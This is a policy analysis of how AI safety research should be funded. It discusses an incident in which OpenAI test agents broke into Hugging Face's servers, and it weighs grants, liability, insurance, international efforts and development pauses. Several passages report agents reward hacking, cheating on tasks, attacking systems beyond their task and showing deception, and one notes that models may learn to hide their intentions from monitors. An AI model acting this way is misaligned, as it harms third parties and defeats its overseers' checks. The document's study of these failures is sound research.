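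The company also had safeguards that it didn't use. It left off some protections deliberately, to measure what the models could do at full strength. That doesn't explain why it also ran the test without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, since watching an agent needn't weaken it. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. (It reached that conclusion in August, after improving its monitors with the incident in mind, so it may overstate how well they would have worked in July.)

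Better care would have contained the agents, but it would not have explained why they cheated. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some increasingly elaborate cheating. Researchers have known about this problem, called reward hacking, for at least a decade, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the cases it has seen but still misses some. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

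The obvious remedies can backfire. CNAS warns in *Off Target* that training a model not to write down bad intentions may teach it to hide them. Some agents in the incident recognized that the break-in was wrong and refused to join. Making every agent do that is a research problem that OpenAI has not yet fully solved.

The break-in is better evidence of weak incentives than of missing knowledge. OpenAI already had tools that would probably have limited the damage, and more federal research wouldn't have helped if the company hadn't used those results either. The incident does fit the economic argument in one way, because some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. But legal liability could also make developers pay for such damage. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident.

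Politicians have drawn different lessons from the incident. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte cited the incident as a reason to strengthen CAISI, which he thinks will need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

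Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. The case for research will get stronger as models get better at finding weaknesses, because developers will be less able to rely on containment and will need to know more about why models misbehave.

### The genome and nuclear comparisons

ARI cites the Human Genome Project as an example of what federal research can achieve. Between 1990 and 2003, the project worked out the order of nearly all of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA and published the result for anyone to use. As ARI says, it was a public good that later researchers built on.

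AI safety, however, lacks the project's clear endpoint, because nobody can list everything a model must do to count as safe. Researchers also have less access to frontier models, which belong to a few companies, than they had to human DNA, which any laboratory could obtain.

Some safety research, such as building shared tests and datasets, does resemble the genome project. But Esposito and Zhang show why tests need continual spending. As models improve, they solve the easier questions, which then no longer distinguish one model from another. Publishing the questions makes this worse, because developers may train models on them. The human genome, by contrast, became more useful when it was published, and is still useful decades later. The Atlantic Council's commission also wants much more federal money, but it rejects a single narrow project in AI. Its comparison is with the Manhattan Project,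 however, not the genome project.

ARI also cites the National Institutes of Health, whose grants it says increased patents without crowding out private investment. Even if that is right, patent counts are weak evidence of whether research made anything safer.

In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told Congress that a major AI accident could erase America's lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. The Atlantic Council's commission likewise warns that serious failures could set the AI industry back by years.

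Accidents were only part of nuclear power's troubles. American utilities had been canceling reactors for several years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Opponents could also fight a reactor at a particular site, whereas a company can release an AI model to the whole country in a day. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training and delayed its Astra model, but released it within months. An accident that killed people might have a much larger effect.

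If one company's accident can hurt the whole industry, its rivals have a reason to pay for safety together. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear utilities set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards at their plants. Fear of a shared setback can therefore lead to an industry consortium as well as a federal program.

Matheny's more hopeful comparison is with aircraft, cars and medicines. He argues that government involvement in standards and testing in those industries led to safer products, consumer trust and market leadership. But the government regulated these industries as well as paying for research. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The comparison therefore supports mandatory testing at least as much as it supports a larger research budget.

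## The case for leaving most of the research to companies and donors

Some people would leave most AI safety and security research to the companies that build frontier models, with donors paying for work that the companies neglect. They argue that the companies have the models, the computers and most of the specialists, and that they lose customers and get sued successfully when their products fail. They would accept some federal research, but only if the government first showed what companies and donors won't fund.

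### What companies have that universities lack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI traced some of their cheating to rewards it had given by mistake during training. A professor with a federal grant and eight chips could show that bad rewards teach a small model to cheat, but couldn't find the bad rewards in OpenAI's system. OpenAI's staff could also correct the mistake in the next model without first publishing a paper and persuading a company to act on it.

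Some of the companies' critics accept part of this case. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) concedes that people inside the companies have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public.

Outsiders can do such work when a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research learned more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than OpenAI had at first. Both are nonprofits, so the example supports the case for private research. But it also suggests that researchers need access to a company's models more than they need jobs there.

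Companies can also move a researcher to a new problem in an afternoon, while NSF aims to answer most grant applicants within six months. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A professor who applied for an NSF grant that day might hear back in late February, and might not have a new doctoral student until the fall.

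The argument from customers and liability works best when the customer is the one harmed. If an AI agent deletes a law firm's files, the firm can cancel its contract and perhaps sue. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces add to the pressure from liability in such cases. If a stranger's agent attacks a company's servers, the company can also sue, but it may have no contract to cancel.

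Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic go further and deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. According to Nolan, they say more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. The greater damage could outweigh the drop in failures. If a new model fails a tenth as often but each failure does 20 times as much damage, the expected damage doubles.

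### Naming the market failure

*Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, by Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the economic argument for restraint. The three were advising the White House on its AI plan. They would first ask why the market might not produce the result that policymakers want, and then whether the benefits of a policy to fix the problem would exceed its costs. Given how much companies spend on AI research, they write, "it is hard to believe that there is overall underinvestment". They add that companies may turn out to have invested too much.

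But this claim is about AI research as a whole. A company can spend too much on making its models more capable and too little on finding out why they cheat. Total research spending would then look ample, but safety research would still be short of money.

Wallsten and colleagues want "robust funding" for university researchers, as well as research at DARPA and the Energy Department, and they think NIST should develop ways to measure AI. They mainly object to the government choosing which technologies should win, though they make an exception for agencies that need AI for their own missions. Someone could accept all of this and still support a fairly large federal program.

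The test is useful because the right remedy depends on the kind of market failure. If a finding would help everyone but nobody can sell it, a grant makes sense. If a developer doesn't pay for the harm its agents do to strangers, stricter liability might work better. If customers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, independent testing would help more than another interpretability grant.

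The test is harder to apply to catastrophes. Wallsten and colleagues point out that nobody has reliable estimates of how likely an AI system is to act beyond human control, or how costly that would be. They conclude that the government should study such risks carefully before regulating them, which is a reason to fund some research. They wrote this in March 2025, more than a year before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems.

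### What companies and donors pay for now

The three leading American developers all have safety researchers. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads work on alignment and Samuel Marks leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. OpenAI has a Safety Systems team, whose work includes the safety reports released with its major models. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

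Outsiders can't easily check how much these teams get, because a company can change a team's computing budget without telling anyone. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on aligning superintelligent AI. Fortune later reported that the team never received it, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on an effective altruism forum.

The companies have pooled much less money than they spend on their own. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million, some of it from donors. CAISI gets about that much in a year. In September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The fund's small size is roughly what one would expect if each member hoped the others would pay,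 though companies also share research by publishing it.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single call for proposals. That is about twice the one-year funding that the Federation of American Scientists counted for NSF's dedicated trustworthy AI programs. Schmidt Sciences, another donor, announced $10 million for AI safety science the same month.

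The largest pledge came from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI, without saying how much each would get. If 1% went to safety research, that would be $250 million.

Donors can decide quickly and can support researchers whose findings embarrass a company. They can also lose interest, and nobody can vote them out. Some also have financial ties to the companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so the grants it can afford depend on the success of the company whose risks those grants are supposed to reduce.

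### Whether public money would replace private money

People who favor private research worry that public funding would often crowd out private funding. For example, NSF might pay for a new $10 million safety test that a donor was about to fund. If the donor then funds a different safety project, the field gains $10 million, but if the donor gives the money to a museum, the public has paid for a test it would have got anyway.

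Evidence from other fields is mostly against leaving the research to companies and donors. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) examines grants from the National Institutes of Health. Simply comparing fields by how much funding they received would be misleading, because the agency may give more to those that are already promising, so the paper uses quirks in how the agency ranks proposals. Committees score applications in their own scientific area, but each institute then combines the rankings and pays for projects until its money runs out. As a result, some areas get more than others for reasons that have little to do with their prospects.

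The economists then traced links from grants to later company patents. An extra $10 million in grants led to 2.3 more private patents, or about one for every $4 million. A 2018 summary from NBER, the economics research organization that issued the paper, gives the figure as 2.7. *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* (Ouellette 2018), a law professor's review, notes that the study found no measurable crowding out. This is probably the evidence behind ARI's claim about the institutes.

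Drug companies build on public research because they can patent the resulting drug. An AI company that adopts a published method for catching models that cheat gets a better-behaved model, but often has nothing new to sell. Safety grants may therefore attract less private money than medical grants do, even if they don't drive any away.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied a much larger part of the economy in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years and records of French companies from 1980 to 2015. To test whether military research spending caused changes in private research, they used changes in military research budgets that followed events such as wars and changes of government. When these budgets rise, aerospace gets far more of the money than textiles, so the economists could compare how private research responded in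 each industry.

Moretti and colleagues found that public money attracted private money. In the 2025 published version of their paper, a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to 5% to 6% more private research in the same industry. They estimated that about $3.0 billion of military research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar.

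It would be a mistake to apply their percentage to AI safety. If *R* is private research spending, *S* is public spending and ε is the percentage rise in *R* for each 1% rise in *S*, then

extra private dollars per extra public dollar ≈ ε × *R*/*S*

Moretti and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent increase in public research spending raises private research spending by 0.518 percent. Suppose companies spend $500 million a year on safety research and the government spends $100 million. Each extra public dollar would then attract $2.59 of private money. If the government spent only $10 million, the figure would be almost $26. The predicted amount rises as the public program shrinks, which suggests that this calculation doesn't work for a field the government has hardly started to fund.

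The reasons for the effect also apply only partly to AI. According to Moretti and colleagues, public money can cover the fixed cost of a laboratory, help companies that can't borrow, or produce findings that make further research worthwhile. Frontier companies already have laboratories and can raise billions of dollars, so new findings are the most plausible way for federal research to lead them to spend more.

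The best argument that public funding would crowd out private research is that both compete for a limited number of scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee noted that most research spending goes to salaries, and that the number of scientists can't grow quickly. Using American survey data on pay, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Companies without federal money therefore also had to pay more for the same people. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects might be 30% to 50% too high.

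AI safety has few specialists, so much of any new public money could go to raising their pay instead of expanding research. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers, all in companies, who each cost $500,000 a year, and the government adds $100 million to the $500 million that the companies spend. If no new researchers can enter the field, pay rises by 20% and the country gets no more research. If each 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more researchers, pay rises to about $548,000. The government can then hire 183 people, but the companies can afford 87 fewer than before, so the field grows by only about 95.

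The supply of researchers may be more flexible than that. In an earlier version of the defense study, Moretti and the same co-authors found that companies had hired more researchers as well as paying them more. Many engineers who make models more capable could also learn to work on safety. If one of them left a company for a federal safety project, the company would do less research. Economists would count that as crowding out, but people who worry about AI risk might welcome it.

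Instead of hiring established specialists, a program could also pay to train new researchers, which would increase the supply but take years. If AI systems do much of the research, as the companies intend, the shortage of people may matter less. Researchers would then most need computing power, where the companies' lead over universities is especially large.

Public money can also fund research at private companies. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) examines American patents since the Second World War. Government-funded patents held by private owners made up only about 2% of the total, yet they accounted for roughly a fifth of medium-term swings in productivity and economic growth. They were also associated with strong spillovers to business research. The study is about innovation in general, but it suggests that the government could pay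 for safety research and let companies do some of it.

### Insurance as an alternative to grants

An insurer that has to pay for AI accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless developers more, inspect their safeguards and refuse to cover anyone who won't meet its standards. It can also pay for safety research and give the results to all its customers. Trout thinks this could work for frontier AI, but only with help from the government. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund the research.)

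He would like the main developers to share one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. In the earlier example, a $100 million project would save each of five companies $30 million. A mutual could add $20 million to each member's premium to pay for the project, and expect $150 million less in claims. No company would have to sell the results to its rivals, because the mutual would already benefit from reducing losses at all five.

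Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form on its own. Companies would still be tempted to let others pay, so Congress might have to make insurance compulsory. He favors a requirement that would cover catastrophic risks rather than routine ones, and that a developer couldn't meet with an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. Otherwise, the developer could pay premiums to itself and ignore research that mainly helps others.

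The proposal could fail because insured companies may take less care when someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. To reduce harm overall, the insurer has to prevent more harm than its coverage encourages. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged box-checking and the hiding of information. He expects little benefit for small risks and for failures that hurt a developer's own customers, since developers already have market incentives to prevent those. A badly designed mandate could also make companies buy a lot of routine coverage and do little about disasters.

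Insurers would also have difficulty pricing coverage, because they have little experience of AI catastrophes. Some of the worst outcomes would never lead to a claim. If a foreign government stole a model and used it for spying, the victims might never know whom to sue. Human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim, so insurers have no financial reason to prevent it.

Even where insurance works, it wouldn't leave the research entirely to the market. Trout lists large upfront costs and spillovers among the reasons companies do too little safety research. He accepts much of the public-good argument, but he would have the government require insurance instead of giving grants.

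### The dispute over safety work inside companies

A common objection to company research is that it isn't independent. A safety researcher at OpenAI may find a reason to delay a model, but OpenAI wants to sell the model and pays the researcher's salary. Several people who had worked at the companies made this objection much more prominent in the autumn of 2026.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". But Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, not on safety. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that pressure to win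 would lead to shortcuts later.

He also found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. He had concluded that without government action or an industry-wide slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. That conclusion is a stronger argument for regulating the companies than for moving their research elsewhere.

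Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks, speaking for himself, said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reports. Hubinger later said he thought the risk from current models was low but worried about what they might lead to, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

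These statements are discouraging about the state of the research. But both men criticized their industry in public while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which is a fairly good sign that researchers are free to speak.

Benton (2026) is more critical of the incentives. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton was joining METR to evaluate the companies from outside. His complaint matches the economic case for public funding, but METR shows that a nonprofit can do some of the independent work.

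Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Coxon's resignation. It had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). To judge whether Anthropic keeps that promise, outsiders would need to know which releases it had delayed and why.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more direct evidence about safety work. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and helped write the company's rules for deciding when a model is too risky to release. In an October essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. He objected to its habit of releasing a model, finding problems and then improving the safeguards, and thought the company should work more like a nuclear plant or a busy airport.

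According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson also called for new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to get models to make safe choices when nobody is watching. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he said stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. A federal program could pay for the science, but it wouldn't by itself create those incentives.

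OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. On September 28, it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Internal safety testing can evidently stop a commercial launch, at least when the results are bad enough.

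Within days, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which may well be true. But a company that employs its own critics can always be suspected of dismissing them for their criticism. It couldn't dismiss a university researcher, although it could deny that person access to its models.

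On October 8, Bengio asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. He argued that their work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He didn't condemn those who stayed, but he rejected the argument that each company has to win the race because its rivals would be less responsible.

If many of them followed his advice, the companies might have fewer people able to spot a dangerous model before its release. The departing researchers would also lose much of the access that makes company research valuable. Whether the move would make AI safer depends partly on whether they could still study the best models from outside and whether the companies replaced them with people who cared as much.

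They would also need someone to pay them. Bengio's own alternative is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio says Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October, so the effort is partly public. That is at least 20 times what Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026, although the commitment may cover several years.

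## The cases for shared international research and for limits on AI development first

Two groups doubt that American leadership in safety research is the right goal. One thinks countries should produce safety knowledge together because it is useful everywhere. The other thinks no country's research can keep up unless companies develop AI more slowly. A person can hold either view without the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slower pace but also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Britain has run a shared research fund without making anyone slow down.

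### What governments already share

The economic case for shared research is the public-good argument applied to countries. If the United States paid $40 million of the $100 million project in the earlier example, and other countries paid the rest, it would need 27% of the benefit to break even, instead of two-thirds. But each country would still do better by letting the others pay.

The international network of AI institutes that the United States launched in 2024 has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its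 members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare ways of testing AI agents, and they have finished their first guide to good practice. Such a guide can help developers test agents but not understand why agents cheat.

Britain's Alignment Project pays for research directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and several others had joined, and the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. These figures come from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The list of partners includes no US government agency.

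UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That is about 7% of applications, the same success rate that NSF expects under the president's proposed budget cut. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They include researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford, so Americans already benefit from a fund that their government doesn't pay into, though a British agency decides which American projects get the money.

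The fund has 16 partners, but that evidently doesn't guarantee money every year. In February, the UK AI Security Institute said it would open a second round that summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Talks with China and the Manchester Compact

In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one keeps the word "AI", and neither quoted passage mentions joint research.

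An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's servers, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. This wouldn't require sharing any safety methods, but American officials would need to know quickly whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took four days to work that out after Hugging Face announced its break-in.

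Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
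- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these is a research program, but the compact would increase demand for assurance research because independent experts can't check much without reliable tests. Burnham is also offering UK AISI's expertise to other countries.

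The compact will be slow, and it may not get American support. Burnham hopes leaders will sign it in November 2027 but concedes that the world can't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed international guardrails in September, writing that AI needs only a strong and smart president.

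Some members of Congress prefer a narrower coalition, like the one in the bipartisan House draft, which leaves out China. China isn't in the institutes' network either, and the foreign governments that support the Alignment Project are Canada's and Australia's. A group of allies can agree on tests for the products they buy from one another, but it has much less influence over how a Chinese company trains its agents. Those agents could attack American servers just as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face's.

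### Which results rivals can share

Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can share much of this research while giving up little competitive advantage. Their argument is most plausible for warnings and tests. If an American laboratory publishes evidence that agents learn to cheat when a grader checks only their final answers, a Chinese developer can fix its own grader, and its agents become less likely to break into anyone's servers. The developer also gets a somewhat better product, but Americans get most of what they wanted from the research.

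Methods that make models reliable are harder to judge. If CNAS is right about the military value of trust, publishing such a method would help China's armed forces as well as its hospitals. People who mainly fear accidents will want to publish it, while people who mainly fear a war with China will want to keep it secret.

Research on how to trick a model can also help attackers as well as the defenders trying to fix it. Software researchers usually handle this by telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after the repair. That works poorly for models with public weights, because the maker can't recall the copies. Interpretability research has a similar problem, because a method that finds the part of a model responsible for refusing to help build weapons also shows a thief what to remove.

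Researchers can sometimes share part of a result. A government could tell its partners how it evaluates a model's answers about biological weapons and what counts as failing, but keep the questions secret. It would have little reason to show a rival how it guards model weights.

A federal program could therefore publish its findings on why models misbehave, share newly found weaknesses only with allies until developers fix them, and classify the rest. The classified work would produce fewer spillovers, which weakens the public-good argument for funding it, so it would have to be justified on national security grounds.

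### A halt until research catches up

People who want to start with limits on AI development doubt that research can succeed in the time available. According to The Straits Times, UK AISI told Burnham in a November letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Jacob Coxon had reached a similar conclusion when he left Anthropic.

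The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think developers aren't on track to align superintelligence before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

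These limits would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, though people could go on using existing models. To enforce the limits, governments would track down AI chips and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on algorithms, because better ones can make up for less computation.

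Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's technological lead, hurting financial markets and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They want it anyway because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would probably find these sacrifices absurd. Scher and colleagues don't recommend that the United States stop alone, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

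A halt could last decades, and companies that couldn't sell more powerful models would have less commercial reason to study how to align them, so governments would probably have to fund more of that work. They would also need security research on chips that produce evidence of how they are being used, which their owners can't tamper with. And they would have to check that their safety grants didn't pay for research the agreement prohibited.

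### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should keep improving their models rather than halt, but more slowly, so that safety work has time to catch up. He has become more cautious for two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in worried him, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

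Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show researchers how a deceptive agent behaves. He compares studying deception in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants to use the time for interpretability, testing and more careful operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

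Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has begun working with evaluators. In November, Amodei called for legislation that would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

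OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing and said this had been a main topic of discussion at the company. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants China to slow down eventually while the United States keeps denying it advanced chips.

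In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the legislation but objects to the reasoning behind it. In his view, Amodei has to believe that careful engineering and moderate caution will make AI safe enough, because otherwise Anthropic couldn't justify racing to build it. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short.

This disagreement affects how public money should be spent. If companies mostly need to apply known methods more carefully, they can pay for that themselves, and the government's main job is to make sure they do. If safety depends on discoveries that haven't been made yet, grants for basic research matter more, but nobody can say whether a year or two would be enough to make them.

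Amodei's plan relies mostly on the companies to do the research. Federal money could pay for evaluators who don't depend on the companies they inspect. A slower pace of AI development would also make ordinary grants more useful. A doctoral student who starts this fall may finish in 2031, and the work will help only if the models it describes still resemble the ones companies are building.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

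Some critics object that money meant for safety can speed up AI development. One of the Alignment Project's grants shows how. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. With today's optimizers, researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford team is testing one whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, in the hope that developers could steer training toward aligned solutions. But the AI Security Institute says the team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, a company could use that change to build a stronger model without using the alignment research.

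The grant could still be worthwhile, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their products. But public funding is harder to justify here, because companies have good reason to pay for faster training themselves and government funding is more likely to crowd out private money.

The usual reply is that some safety research does much less to advance capabilities. In the same round, UK AISI funded economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to study the rules and incentives that should surround AI systems in use. A company trying to train its next model faster would probably learn little from this work. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, also won a grant. One part of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue its own goals as little as possible. This project is harder to classify,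 because a system that judges evidence well would also be more useful.

A grant panel could ask how much a project would help someone who cared only about capability. The panel would sometimes guess wrong, but it could still favor the economists' project over one to build a faster optimizer.

### Who gives up the computing power

More safety research usually needs more computing power, and someone has to give it up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economist's model from November, asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. A frontier company divides its computing power into three shares:

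*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Here *x* goes to capability research, *s* to safety research and *i* to customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability, *F*, rises from 0, when AI can take over coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. It grows at the rate

*dF*/*dt* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

where *K* is the company's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and φ(*F*) reflects the fact that better models speed up research. In the baseline ε is ½, so research slows down less than its computing power does. Halving *x* delays the finish by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22.

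Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF*/*dt*] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of keeping a model of a given strength for another month, which gives it more chances to escape control. The second, *k*, is the danger of training a stronger one, and it doesn't depend on how long the company takes. Adding λ over the whole period gives the total hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan borrows a full-speed probability of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. If safety knowledge halved the total hazard, the probability would fall to 50%.

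A regulator tries to minimize *H* while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each level of capability arrives. Gan proves four main results.

The first concerns danger. Taking computing power from capability research slows progress, so there is more time to build up safety knowledge before each new level of capability. But the company is also exposed to *h* for longer at each level. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, and a percentage point of computing power taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the point from customers would reduce the hazard more.

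The second result takes into account the effect on customers. Slower research delays both better models and the day when capability research finishes and frees its computing power. If customers could then use all of that power, their share would rise from 45% to 95%. They would lose a lot from delay, so the computing power for safety should come from their service now. If they could still use only 45%, they would lose little from delay, and capability research should give up some computing power too. The two options break even if customers could use 63.5%.

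The third result is that a sufficiently ambitious safety effort should take resources from capability research as well as from customer service, provided that slowing the research still reduces the hazard enough. This is because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last. In the baseline, the effort should start taking resources from capability research once customers are giving up about 30% of the service they would have received during the 18 months.

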